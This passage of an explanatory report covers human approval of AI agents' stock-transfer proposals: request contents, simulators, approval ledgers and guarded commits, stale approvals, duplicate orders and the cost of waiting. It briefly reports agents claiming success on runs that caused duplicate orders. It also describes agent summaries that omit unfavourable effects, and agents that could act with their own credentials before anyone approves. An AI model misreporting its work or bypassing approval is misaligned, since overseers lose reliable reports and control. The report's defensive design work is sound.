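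Oracle's example contains no random demand, so it assumes that a spare unit will stay spare. The simulation may also use old data, because the planner runs it without refreshing the data, according to Oracle's *How You Simulate Changes to Inventory Rebalancing Recommendations in Replenishment Plans*. She can then compare the two plans knowing that they differ only by her change. But if M1 sold 5 units after the original run, the simulation would still count them as available. If she refreshed the data when she next ran the plan, she would lose the change she had fixed and have to enter it again.

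### What an approval request should contain

A request has to tell the manager what the agent wants to do and what would happen if she refused. It should also tell her what the simulation left out, because that is where her own knowledge is most useful. A request for the medicine transfer could look like this:

| Request to move stock | |
|---|---|
| Action | Send 300 units of the chilled medicine from North to South today. They arrive in 2 days. Transport costs $1,500. |
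| If you do nothing | South loses about 300 sales, worth $12,000. |
| Smaller alternative | Sending 200 units gains about $6,500 after transport, against $9,000 for 300 units. |
| Effect on North | Average lost sales rise from 0 to 19. There is a 1 in 20 chance of losing more than 78. |
| Effect on South | Average lost sales fall from 300 to 19. There is a 1 in 20 chance of losing more than 78. |
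| Range | The gain is above $5,900 in 95% of simulations and never above $10,500. |
| Age of the data | Stock and orders are from 06:00 today. |
| Missing data | Orders that nobody has entered are not included. After this transfer, North has no spare stock for them. Has it promised any? |
| Decide by | The end of day 2. South has about 4 days of stock and the truck takes 2. |
| Hard to undo | Once the medicine leaves North's cold store, the company may be unable to sell it even if the truck turns back. |
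| Your answer | Approve, edit, reject or ask a question. |

The row on missing data is the one most likely to make the manager stop this transfer. A general warning that data may be incomplete would apply to every request, so she would soon learn to skip it. This warning names the depot and includes a question she can answer from memory. The agent can ask it without suspecting a hospital order, because it can work out from the simulation that North will have nothing to spare.

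The simulator can also calculate how large a missing order would have to be to reverse the recommendation. For this transfer, it would have to be just under 250 units if each unit is worth an ordinary $40 sale, and much smaller if failing to deliver also triggers a penalty. Adding this figure would be useful to a manager who knows roughly how much her customers order by phone.

The effects need a separate row for each site because the request would otherwise look entirely good to the manager of South. They also need ranges, which reports from planning agents don't always include, even when the agent has analysed plenty of data. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that the Chinese retailer JD.com uses in its planning. The paper's sample report recommends a monthly sales target of about 120 million yuan for computers.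 It forecasts 15% sales growth if the company raises its holiday promotion budget by 150%, but gives no range and no smaller budget for comparison.

The agent seems to help. Qi and colleagues report that weekly data work took about 40% less time, the stock fulfilment rate rose by 2–3%, and the share of plans within 5% of the actual result rose by 22%. However, JD.com employees co-wrote the paper. It also compares the results with earlier performance instead of a control group, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

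Approval is the simplest of the four answers for the software to handle. The five-site example shows why an edit should trigger a new simulation before anything moves. A rejection should come with a short explanation, such as "North owes 250 units to a hospital", so that the agent doesn't propose the same transfer again the next day.

The option to ask a question may be the most useful of the four when the manager is unsure, though it is easy to leave out. She could ask what happens if North has to deliver 250 units this week, and the simulator would return the second row of the hospital table. Language models are good at translating such questions into inputs for planning software. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes using them this way to answer what-if questions and explain existing tools' recommendations.

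### What current products show

Amazon Connect Decisions, a supply-chain planning product released in April 2026 by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses AI agents to watch stock and orders and recommend what to do about problems (AWS, 2026). According to AWS's *Supply Intelligence*, each recommendation shows the reason for it, the data sources, the constraints and the expected financial impact. The software groups problems with a common cause, so that one late supplier produces a single decision instead of dozens of alerts, and ranks them by the customer's priorities, such as cost or urgency.

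AWS's *Amazon Connect Decisions FAQs* explains that planners can accept, reject or modify a recommendation and ask questions about it in ordinary language. These options cover all four answers in the sample request. The FAQs' description of a recommendation doesn't mention the cost of doing nothing or a range for the financial impact, although the product's demand forecasts include "uncertainty profiles".

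The product recommends transfers but may not be able to carry them out. AWS's *Configuring Action Settings* lists only three actions that the software can perform in a company's ERP system: creating, updating and cancelling a purchase order. All three are off by default, and even when a company turns them on, the software acts only after someone accepts the specific recommendation. A planner who accepted the medicine transfer would presumably have to enter it herself.

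AWS's older planning product scores each possible transfer on distance, carbon emissions, shipping cost and how much it reduces the risk of a shortage, using weights chosen by the company using it, according to AWS's *Insight settings*. The score helps sort a long list quickly, but a manager can't tell from it alone whether an option ranked first because it prevents the largest shortage or because the warehouse is nearby.

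Oracle's Inventory Planning Command Center starts with the shortage rather than the transfer. Oracle's *AI Agentic App* describes a screen that first shows the three shortages putting the most revenue at risk. The planner opens one to see its causes and suggested remedies. She can select remedies and see a graph of the projected stock balance before accepting them. Accepting a remedy doesn't send the order. She can still run the whole plan in simulation mode, and then has to release the orders separately.

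Oracle warns on the same page that its recommendations ignore lead-time and supply limits at upstream locations, and tells planners to review the recommendations carefully. This is a serious gap for a transfer, because the main question is whether North can spare the stock. The software also calculates revenue at risk from the selling price, or from the standard cost if there is no price. A $50,000 contract penalty would therefore probably not appear, even if the hospital's order were in the system.

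Oracle's software for retailers, *Inventory Planning Optimization-Inventory Optimization*, shows more about the sending site. For each proposed transfer between stores, it lists the shipping cost and, for both stores, the stock on hand, in transit, on order and owed to customers. It also shows the quantity it proposes next to the planner's own. If a planner edits a purchase or a warehouse transfer so that it takes more than the warehouse has, the software displays a warning, which the planner can dismiss.

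Microsoft's Procurement Agent, which is still in preview, shows the downstream impact most clearly, but it does so for changes that suppliers make, not for transfers that an agent proposes. Microsoft explains that when a supplier says a delivery will be late, the software follows the recorded links from that delivery to the orders that depend on it. The purchaser sees a table of affected orders, a list of affected warehouses and a graph of projected stock before and after the change. An AI-written summary appears on the same page, so she can check it against the tables.

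Changes with no recorded consequences get the label "No impact", which Microsoft says means the purchaser can safely accept them. But a late delivery to North could cause the company to miss the hospital's order and still get this label, because nothing in the system links the delivery to the hospital. "No impact on recorded orders" would be more accurate.

### When the agent and the simulator make the same mistake

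The agent proposes the medicine transfer, and the simulator estimates a gain of $9,000. Both read the same ERP system, so they miss the same order. Although two separate programs appear to support the transfer, their agreement gives the manager no evidence that the records are complete.

The explanation of a problem and the recommended response can also share assumptions. In Amazon Connect Decisions, guidelines written by the company shape both the analysis of a problem's cause and the recommendation, according to AWS's *Configuring Insights*. That keeps the advice in line with company practice. But if a guideline wrongly said that North always has spare stock in spring, the explanation and the recommendation would both rest on that error and still be consistent with each other.

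The problem may be worse if language models also play the companies inside the simulation, as they do in *SCSimulator* (2026), a tool for choosing supply-chain partners. Long and colleagues found that AI agents order erratically in the Beer Game. A simulation with the same model in every role could make erratic ordering look normal.

#### Checking the simulator

The usual check on the simulator is a back-test. A company can restore the records as they stood before each of its last few hundred transfers, simulate those transfers and compare the predictions with what happened. It should check the predicted ranges as well as the averages. If 20% of the transfers had results in or below the worst 5% of those predicted for them, the simulator underestimates the risk of bad results.

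A back-test of a transfer can use only one of the two outcomes, because the company either sent the goods or didn't. If it sent them, it never finds out how many sales South would have lost without them. Sales records also understate demand at a depot that ran out, since most systems don't record customers who leave because an item is out of stock. Back-tests are therefore better for checking predicted stock levels than predicted gains.

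*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfect back-test can miss errors in the what-if answers of simulators written by language models. One such program simulated loan applications. It ignored the recorded times for filling in a form and always assumed one day, but it still reproduced every recorded outcome because every past applicant had taken exactly one day. When the researchers asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, the program's answer was a full day late.

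The same could happen with the medicine. If every past truck from North took two days, a simulator that hard-coded two days would pass every back-test. It would give the wrong answer when the manager asked what happens if the truck takes five.

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built a checker called Vouch that tests the simulator on the kind of change in the question. For example, it might add an hour to another applicant's form and check that that applicant's results change and that nothing earlier does. The tests don't require a known correct answer, only rules that any correct simulator must obey. If a test fails, or no suitable test can run, Vouch withholds the simulator's answer and gives a reason.

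The researchers tested Vouch on programs written by two of Anthropic's models, with questions about manufacturing, computer operations, loans and pharmacy work. The programs gave 277 wrong answers, 4.4% of the total. A check against history left 207 wrong answers, and Vouch left 5 while releasing answers to 80.1% of the questions. Nearly all of the improvement came from one of the three systems for generating programs. Where the programs made no errors, or the history check already caught them, Vouch added nothing. Vouch also couldn't handle a change in the rules. After the researchers added one worker to a team, every program failed the history check and Vouch released no answers.

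A company can also build a second model independently. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) describes three simulation models that agreed with each other but not with a published model built by an expert. The disagreement led the researchers to an error in the expert's model, and after they corrected it, the results matched to within 1%. AI agents have made such models much cheaper to build, so a company can now afford a second one for important decisions. The second model would catch a mistake in the first one's logic, but if it reads the same ERP system, it will also miss the hospital's order.

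#### Finding what the records leave out

Before a large transfer, the agent could look for information missing from the simulation by searching the sales team's email for promised deliveries or asking the person who runs North's warehouse. A physical count would reveal stock that exists only on paper. These checks take time, so they make most sense when a missing fact could reverse the decision.

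Sensitivity tests can identify those facts. The program changes one assumption, runs the simulation again and records the difference. Raising the daily standard deviation from 15 to 20 units lowers the transfer's average gain from about $9,000 to $8,500, so the transfer still looks worthwhile. Adding an order for 250 units at North turns the gain into a loss. Calling North to check for such an order is therefore more useful than getting a better estimate of how much daily demand varies.

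The company can also simulate unrecorded orders without knowing what they are. If 5% of transfers run into an unrecorded order and lose $50,000 (the rate and loss assumed earlier for bad proposals), the simulator can add such an order to 5% of its runs. The average gain then falls from $9,000 to about $6,000, so the transfer still looks worthwhile. But the range of outcomes now includes a 1 in 20 chance of losing about $50,000, which gives the manager a reason to ask about unrecorded orders before she approves.

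Amazon Connect Decisions partly helps with both problems. It flags missing or problematic data fields and lets planners see back-test results before they rely on it. A check for blank fields can find a missing lead time, but not an order that was never recorded. According to AWS's *Adaptive Intelligence*, the product also learns from whether planners accept, reject or modify its recommendations. It could learn about the hospital if the manager rejected the transfer and gave her reason. If she approved the transfer without noticing the problem, the system might count a $50,000 mistake as a success unless somebody later recorded the outcome.

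#### Who writes the summary

An agent that summarises its own proposal can mislead the manager even when every number is correct. It might mention the 281 sales saved at South and leave out the 19 lost at North. The safest remedy is a fixed form that the simulator fills in directly, with a row for every affected site. The agent can add an explanation below, marked as its own.

If the company wants a written explanation, a separate program can check it. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) presents MechSim, a system that maps a simulator's variables, assumptions and cause-and-effect links. A language model then writes an explanation, and each claim must match a path on that map and agree with the simulator's results. Where possible, the system also tests a claim by changing the assumption behind it and rerunning the simulation. Yang and colleagues tried this on epidemics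 and supply chains, including a model of the Beer Game, and report better explanations and more reliable decisions.

For this transfer, such a check would reject the claim that North can easily spare 300 units, because North's average lost sales rise from 0 to 19 in the simulation. It would accept the claim that the transfer leaves every recorded order covered on average, which is true, but a manager in a hurry could easily overlook the word "recorded".

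## How software holds a transfer until it is approved

Once the simulation has run, the agent's request to move 300 units goes to the manager, who may not answer for hours. The software has to stop the agent and save its place until she answers, then carry out exactly what she approved. Existing tools handle the pause well, but making sure the right transfer leaves North takes more work.

### Pausing and resuming

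Developers usually build the pause with a framework, a ready-made library for running agents or other jobs with many steps. One example is LangChain's LangGraph. According to its documentation, a program calls a function named `interrupt` when it needs a person's answer. LangGraph then saves the program's state under an identifier and passes the details of the request to whatever screen the manager uses. The program can wait indefinitely. When she answers, the screen sends her answer back with the same identifier, and LangGraph loads the saved state and continues. The company can also define what a valid answer looks like, for example a yes or no and a whole number of units, and LangGraph rejects anything else.

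When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the whole step that contains the pause, so any code before the pause runs again. If that code had set aside 300 units at North, it would set aside another 300 when the manager answered. LangChain therefore advises developers to put lasting changes after the pause or in a separate step.

Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, can also hold an action until a person approves it. In its sample program *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a language model proposes an action, and if the action is risky, the program waits for a message containing the decision and the request's ID. If nobody answers within five minutes, the default limit, the program cancels the action. Waiting uses no computing power, and the timer is not lost if the program crashes.

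The manager of the medicine depots has until the end of day 2, so the company would set a longer limit and send reminders. Phillip's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* shows how to do this in Temporal. The request goes to a named approver, who by default gets a reminder every 24 hours, up to three times. If she misses the deadline, the request goes to a backup. Daily reminders are too infrequent for a two-day decision, but the company can shorten the interval. Neither program treats a missing reply as approval.

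### Why an approval message is not enough

In Temporal's sample, a person approves an action by sending the job's ID, the request's ID, the word "approve" and a comment. This message doesn't identify the medicine, the quantity or the depots. The message restarts the program, which then sends whatever order it has at that point.

That order may differ from the one the manager reviewed. For example, if the agent uses a language model to write the order again after she approves it, the model may change the quantity to 350 units or choose another batch. Even an unchanged order may no longer make sense if North sold more than expected while she was deciding. The message may also come from someone with no authority to approve transfers.

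The agent's own access is a more basic problem. When a manager releases a transfer herself, the same login proves her authority and lets her create the order. With an agent, she often approves on one screen while the agent uses its own credential (a password or digital key) for the ERP system. If that credential lets the agent create transfers, the ERP system will accept its order whether or not she has answered. Her approval then controls the transfer only if the agent waits for her answer and follows it.

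LangChain advises companies that record approvals in a separate system to have the program look up the decision there. The program should treat the message that restarts it only as a sign that the person has returned.

### Guarded commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the software must verify an approval before it can act. Its main example is a coding agent whose changes need a reviewer's approval before they enter a shared codebase, but the design also suits the transfer of a truckload of medicine.

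The design stores every approval in a ledger, a record where software can add entries but can't change or delete them. Each entry includes the evidence the approver saw. Only a separate program, the commit adapter, has the credential for the irreversible action, so the agent can create the transfer only by sending the adapter a request. The adapter finds the approval in the ledger, checks four conditions and writes the order to the ERP system only if all of them hold.

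When each run starts, the software also fixes which version of the company's approval policy applies and which ledger entries count. The four conditions would work as follows for the 300 units.

1. Every path to the action has an approval of the right kind. The agent might propose the transfer during a weekly review or after an urgent shortage alert. If the urgent route led straight to the truck, a validator would reject the plan. Approving the $1,500 freight charge wouldn't count as approving the transfer. The adapter also checks the path that the run actually took, which the software records without relying on the language model.

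2. The approval rests on the same policy and ledger entries as the run. Suppose that on Tuesday the company starts requiring a regional manager for chilled medicines. An approval that a depot manager gave under Monday's policy can't release a transfer from a run that starts on Tuesday.

3. The action is the one that the manager reviewed. The ledger stores a hash of the order, which is a short code computed from its full contents. Changing 300 to 350 changes the hash, so the adapter refuses the order. If the manager herself changes 300 to 50, the ledger stores hashes of the original, her edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.

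4. Any reused or automatic approval is valid. The software can reuse last week's approval only if the policy is the same, the circumstances match and the person who gave it still has the authority. It must also write a new entry that points back to her original decision. An automatic rule, such as one for gloves, must pass the checks that the policy sets for it.

Reusing an approval is safe only if the comparison covers everything that mattered to the decision. Two requests for 300 units could match on stock, forecast and price even if a hospital had phoned in an order between them. For this medicine, a company would do better to ask for approval each time.

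#### The approval record

Phillip's sample program records the time, the job, the action, the person and a free-text comment. This shows that someone gave approval, but an auditor would also want to know what that person saw. A record based on the guarded-commit design would contain more information.

| Part of the record | Entry for the medicine transfer |
|---|---|
| Action | 300 units from North to South, leaving today, with a hash of the full order |
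| Evidence | The request and simulation results as she saw them, with stock figures from 06:00 |
| Display | The version of the screen that showed her the evidence |
| Decision | Approved, edited or rejected, with the exact change if she edited it |
| Approver | Her identity and proof that she had the authority |
| Rules | The version of the approval policy and the ledger entries that counted |
| Time | When she decided |
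| Origin | A new decision, or a link to the earlier approval or rule behind it |

The software has to save a copy of the evidence for an approval, because an auditor who opens a link to the live stock screen a year later would see the stock levels at that time. A comment field is still useful, since even a full copy can't include what the manager learned from a phone call. For medicines, the law may also specify who must sign and how.

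#### What the tests found

Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the validator on 999 synthetic plans. Some were sound, while others had a missing approval, an approval of the wrong kind or one that covered only some of the paths. The validator classified all of them correctly. Because the researchers wrote the plans and the faults themselves, this shows that the checking method works as designed, but not how well a real company could keep an agent from bypassing it.

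They then rebuilt approval records from 271,035 public cases in which people had reviewed code changes, translations or writing suggestions. Where a case included the reviewed material, the rebuilt record reproduced it exactly. They also calculated how many reviews the software could have avoided by reusing earlier decisions, and how often the result would have differed from the person's actual decision.

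| | Cases | Reviews avoided by reuse | Disagreement | Reviews avoided with automatic rules added | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | no rule | no rule |

The disagreement figures are shares of all cases, including those a person still reviewed. Among the writing suggestions that skipped review, about 38% would have had a different outcome, even though the recorded circumstances matched. Stock and demand change every day, so exact matches for transfers would probably be rare, as they were for code.

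One automatic rule doubled the disagreement in translation. It let short passages on low-risk subjects skip review if they used the right glossary terms and had the right structure. People had changed about 63% of the passages that the rule let through. Some of their edits smoothed clumsy sentences or moved phrases, which the rule's checks didn't cover. Many of the edits may have been a matter of taste, so a change doesn't always mean the passage had an error. Still, the ledger showed which rule had released each passage, so the researchers could trace the problem to this one. A company would want to find a bad rule for transfers just as quickly.

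The public cases contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the savings from reuse are estimates of what might be possible. Bindschaedler and colleagues also didn't compare their design with an approval system in real use. The design allows for one approver at each gate, so a company that requires two people for financial control would have to extend it. It relies on the adapter and the ledger working correctly and on the agent having no other route to the ERP system.

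Above all, the design can't show that an approval was wise. If the manager forgot about the hospital and clicked "approve", the 300 units would still meet all four conditions.

### When an approval goes stale

None of the four conditions checks whether the stock at North has changed since the manager saw it, so her approval can still match the order after her reasons for giving it no longer hold. LangChain advises programs to read inventory, prices and policy again after a long pause, but the company still has to decide which changes should cancel an approval.

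*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) separates the approval of an action from the permission to carry it out. In its example, an insurance agent can approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval stays in the log as a valid decision on the facts at the time, but the permission to pay lapses and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. The old permission would not return even if the estimate later fell back to $4,800.

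To recheck a permission only when a relevant fact changes, the software has to list the facts that each decision relied on. Bhadane and colleagues compared this approach with cancelling a permission after any change to the case. In five cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, the second method triggered 74 new checks and cancelled five permissions unnecessarily. Checking only the relevant facts triggered none.

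For the medicine, even a list of relevant facts needs some tolerance. North sells about 60 units a day, and if every sale cancelled the approval, the transfer would never go ahead. Daily demand has a standard deviation of 15 units, so the company might cancel a day-old approval if North's available stock is more than 45 units below forecast. Ordinary demand would cause that less than once in 700 days. If someone entered the hospital's order in time, available stock would drop by 250 at once and the adapter would stop the truck, giving the company a second chance to catch the order.

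Rechecking creates more work for managers. Bhadane and colleagues ran 42 scripted cases through their system, including 15 in which an approval became invalid before the action was complete. The system detected all 15, stopping 14 of the actions before they went ahead and compensating for the one that already had. However, the share of proposed actions that went to a person rose from 11.6% to 32.6%. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and compared their system with one that never rechecked, so the results are weak evidence of how often approvals become invalid in practice.

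An approval should also expire at a fixed time. In the example, that could be the end of day 2, the deadline in the request. After that, the agent would have to run a new simulation and ask for approval again.

The company can prevent some changes by reserving the stock while the manager decides. Microsoft's *Inventory Visibility reservations* describes "soft reservations", which reduce the quantity available to other orders without moving anything. They stop two systems from promising the same box, but they wouldn't solve the hospital problem, because North has enough stock to reserve both 300 units for South and 250 for the hospital. The company would still need a new simulation to see how little that leaves for ordinary customers. If the manager rejects the transfer or lets it expire, the software has to release the 300 units.

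### Extra and repeated orders

The ERP system may do more than the manager approved. For example, a correct transfer of 300 units out of North could reduce North's stock below the reorder point and automatically trigger a purchase from the factory that nobody reviewed.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that looks for such side effects. It makes the changes provisionally in the database, lists everything that would change and compares that list with what the company approved. If they differ, it cancels all the changes. In a test on twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 that would have left wrong data. A simpler safeguard, which cancelled changes only when a tool reported an error, accepted all 117. The approved list has to include routine side effects, such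 as the creation of a packing list, or the system will block good transfers. EffectMatch can't hold a booking with an outside haulier this way and can only check afterwards what happened.

Repeated orders usually begin with a lost or late reply. The adapter sends the transfer order, and the connection times out. If the adapter resends the order and the first one did arrive, 600 units leave North. That depot would then have 300 units for expected sales of 600, and would lose about $12,000 in sales while South held far more than it needed.

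An agent can reduce duplicate orders by checking whether an order exists before sending it again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this in 25,930 simulated runs with nine language models. When an action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the best models checked first and repeated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and sent it again, which caused a duplicate in 56% of cases. Until a slow request arrives, it looks the same as one that never will. Waiting before checking helps only if the company knows the longest possible delay. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

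A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. If the receiving system gets two requests with the same label, it carries out only one. Offering such keys for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% in Li's tests. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second, so the surrounding software should create the key rather than the agent. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report is poor evidence that only one truck departed.

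Bindschaedler and colleagues compute the idempotency key from the approval record, which ties each approval to one transfer however often the adapter retries, provided the ERP system supports this. Microsoft's *Inventory Visibility public APIs* describes a unique ID for every stock change that serves the same purpose. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes a common web standard, but it was still a draft in October 2026.

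Two copies of the adapter could also try to use one approval at the same moment, so the software has to check the approval and mark it as used in a single step. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, tested a single-use permission with 32 simultaneous attempts, and exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. A manager could still enter the transfer by hand because she thinks the first attempt failed. To prevent this, her screen needs to show the first attempt's status as "unknown" until someone has checked with the depot.

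### When something fails after approval

Some failures happen too late for any check to catch. The haulier may cancel after North has packed the goods, or someone may enter the hospital's order after the truck has left. The company then needs a compensating action, a new action that repairs as much of the damage as possible.

Before the truck leaves, compensation is simple. The software can cancel the transfer order and release the reserved stock, and the warehouse can put the boxes back in the cold store. The company can approve these steps in advance in its policy, since they cost little and leave the medicine in controlled storage.

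Once the shipment has left, the company could have it returned for another $1,500. That is far less than the $50,000 penalty, but a return helps only if the medicine gets back in time and is still fit for sale. Supplying the hospital from South might work better. South would lose about 250 ordinary sales, worth $10,000, but the company would avoid the penalty if the delivery arrived on time.

These options have different costs and risks, so the manager's approval of the original transfer can't cover them. Zhang and colleagues require new authority for any compensating action and for any retry that counts as a new action. The agent should therefore simulate the return and the delivery from South, and send the manager a new request. The ledger should keep both decisions even if the goods end up back at North, so that people can later explain why the truck made the trip.

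## What waiting for approval costs

The earlier estimate of an approval gate's value left out the cost of waiting. Waiting costs nothing only while a request has slack, which is the time a decision can wait before the delay causes a loss. A request with two days of slack can sit unread overnight without loss, but if it sits unread over a weekend, the delay can cost more than the gate saves.

### Where the time goes

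The delay has five parts: simulation, notification, queue, review and execution. Computers usually finish the simulation and send the notification within minutes, which most companies that run agents could accept. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no explicit time limit.

Good measurements of the queue and the review are harder to find. The closest are for purchase requests. APQC's *Cycle time in days to issue a purchase order*, which covers 1,250 companies, gives a median of 2.0 days from receiving a request to releasing the order, weekends included. Procurify's *2026 Mid-Market Procurement Benchmark Report* gives 2025 medians of 41 hours at small companies and 66 hours at large ones. Procurify sells purchasing software and took the figures from its own customers, so companies with less organised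 purchasing may be slower. Both benchmarks include other work, such as preparing the order, and neither shows how much of the time is approval.

Companies often take days or weeks to respond to disruptions. McKinsey's *Supply chains* reports an average of two weeks to plan and execute a response, based on a McKinsey (2024) survey of 88 supply-chain leaders. Supply Chain Movement's *83% of supply chains unable to respond to disruptions within 24 hours* reports an average of five days in a survey of 1,800 decision-makers, with 17% of companies able to respond within 24 hours. The research firm IDC ran that survey for Kinaxis, which sells planning software. Blue Yonder's *Fewer Supply Chain Leaders Say Their Organizations Are Ready for the Future* (2026), also a vendor's survey, reports that 20% of leaders can respond to geopolitical disruptions within 24 hours and 38% need more than a week.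 The two averages differ so much that the respondents probably had different kinds of disruption in mind. All three surveys include time spent on analysis and execution, so they provide little evidence of how much delay approval gates add.

A company can get better figures from its own software. Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *Why am I Waiting?*, developed a method that uses the timestamps in a company's records to divide waiting time among five causes:

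- the request waits for others so that someone can process them together;
- the person is busy with requests that arrived earlier;
- the person is busy with requests that arrived later but went first;
- the person is off duty;
- something outside the process holds it up.

The right way to shorten a delay depends on its cause. A second manager helps when the first is busy, but if both have the weekend off, a request made on Friday evening still waits until Monday.

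The software would have to record when each request was ready, when the manager opened it and when she decided. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends measuring what an agent does during a delay. For example, the agent might send some of North's stock to a third depot while the medicine request waits.

### Slack in the medicine example

South has 4 days of stock and the truck takes 2 days, so the manager has 2 days to approve the transfer. If demand is average, waiting up to 2 days loses no sales, but each day of delay after that loses 50 sales, or $2,000.

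| Request raised | Manager reads it | Wait | Time beyond the slack | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | Tuesday 14:00 | 4 hours | none | $0 |
| Friday 18:00 | Monday 08:00 | 62 hours | 14 hours | about $1,170 |
| Friday 18:00, before a public holiday | Tuesday 08:00 | 86 hours | 38 hours | about $3,170 |

With a manager who catches half of the bad proposals, a delay over an ordinary weekend makes the gate lose about $110 per proposal. Without the delay, the gate was worth about $970 per proposal. The delay costs $1,170 only when a good transfer eventually goes ahead, which happens 92% of the time, so it averages about $1,080 per proposal.

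This calculation assumes demand is exactly average. If it varies as in the earlier simulation, the weekend delay costs only about $680, because units that arrive too late for some customers help cover a shortage later in the ten days. The gate would still be worth about $340, roughly a third of its value without the delay.

Varying demand also makes the deadline less exact. If the manager approves the transfer at the end of day 2, South has an even chance of running out before the truck arrives. Setting the deadline 12 hours earlier reduces that chance to about one in five.

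The evidence gets older while the request waits, but uncertainty does not always grow steadily with age. *Information Latency* (2026) points out that moderately old news of a disruption can leave more uncertainty than either fresh or very old news. If the road between the depots closed an hour ago, it is probably still closed, and if it closed two months ago, it has probably reopened. If it closed a few days ago, it could be either, so the manager should check again before she relies on the report.

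The same paper explains why irregular updates are worse than the same number of regular ones. This also applies to when a manager checks her requests. If requests arrive at random times and she checks at 08:00 and 20:00 every day, the average request waits 6 hours. If she checks at 08:00 and 10:00 instead, it waits about 10 hours, because most requests arrive during the 22-hour gap.

### Why queues grow so quickly

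Even a manager who is always at her desk can fall behind. The simplest queueing formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that most are quick to handle but a few take much longer, and that she takes them in order. If λ requests arrive per hour and she can handle μ per hour, the mean time from a request's arrival to her decision is

mean time = 1 / (μ − λ).

For a manager who can handle 10 requests an hour, the formula gives the following times.

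| Requests per hour | Share of her time in use | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |

Going from 8 to 9.5 requests an hour adds 19% to the approver's work and quadruples the average delay. At 9.5 an hour, one request in twenty takes more than 6 hours. At 10 or more, the queue never stops growing.

Queues also get longer when some requests take far more work than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the mean wait before a reviewer starts on a task:

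mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m.

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, m is the mean time a task takes, and c² measures how much that time varies (its variance divided by m²). In their example, a person needs one hour for a task, with little variation. With AI, the person spends half an hour reviewing a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and takes hours to fix. The mean time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours, the mean wait therefore rises from 33 minutes to 42. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because a team working without AI is then close to its limit.

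A bad transfer can also return to the manager, who then has to decide how to repair the damage while everything else in her queue waits.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that even a fully alert reviewer has a rational reason to check less when she is busy. Each minute she spends on one draft delays the others, so she should skip checking drafts whose risk of error is below a threshold. In their example, making risky drafts more common raises that threshold from about 11% to 33%, so she skips more drafts when more of them are wrong. The threshold falls as the loss from an error rises, which is a good reason to state the largest plausible loss on every request.

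### Choosing what to send to a busy manager

Fixed escalation rules send the manager the same kinds of request whether her queue is empty or has fifty requests in it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied a rule that takes the queue into account. In their setting, an AI system on a social platform decides whether to keep or remove each post and whether to send it to a human reviewer. The system's decision stands until a reviewer reverses it, and a wrong one does harm until then.

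Their rule sends a post to a reviewer if

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q,

where r is the expected harm per period of relying on the AI system, ℓ is the number of periods the post stays relevant, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β is a constant that sets how much harm justifies a longer queue. With an empty queue, almost any doubtful post goes to a person. As the queue grows, only posts with more at stake do.

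The expected harm r depends on how widely outcomes vary, as well as on their average. A fixed threshold typically sends reviewers the posts whose average harm is close to the borderline. But posts that look safe on average and occasionally turn out to be terrible may deserve the reviewer's time more. The medicine transfer is similar, since it usually gains $9,000 but occasionally loses $50,000.

Lykouris and Weng compared the rule with an idealised planner that also has a limited number of reviewers. If a system sends either no posts or every post to human reviewers, its extra loss relative to the planner can grow in proportion to how long posts stay relevant. With their rule, the guaranteed limit on that loss grows only with the square root of that time, so it is 10 times higher when posts stay relevant 100 times as long. In a simulation where the number of reviewers repeatedly fell from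 nine to two, their rule came close to the planner's results. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the changing number of reviewers.

An AI system that learns only from reviewed cases can't learn about the types of cases it never sends for review. In another simulation, a version of the rule that considered only the immediate benefit of a review never sent one type of post to a reviewer, so the system never learned that 95% of those posts were harmful. The remedy was to reserve one place in the queue for a post the system could learn from. A company could likewise send its manager an occasional glove transfer to check whether the agent handles gloves as well as everyone assumes.

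The rule would have to change for transfers, because a manager can't undo the dispatch of chilled medicine the way a reviewer can take down a harmful post at any time. The provisional decision would have to be keeping the goods at North, and the harm from waiting would be South's lost sales. Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers are always right, which makes sending them a case look more valuable than it is.

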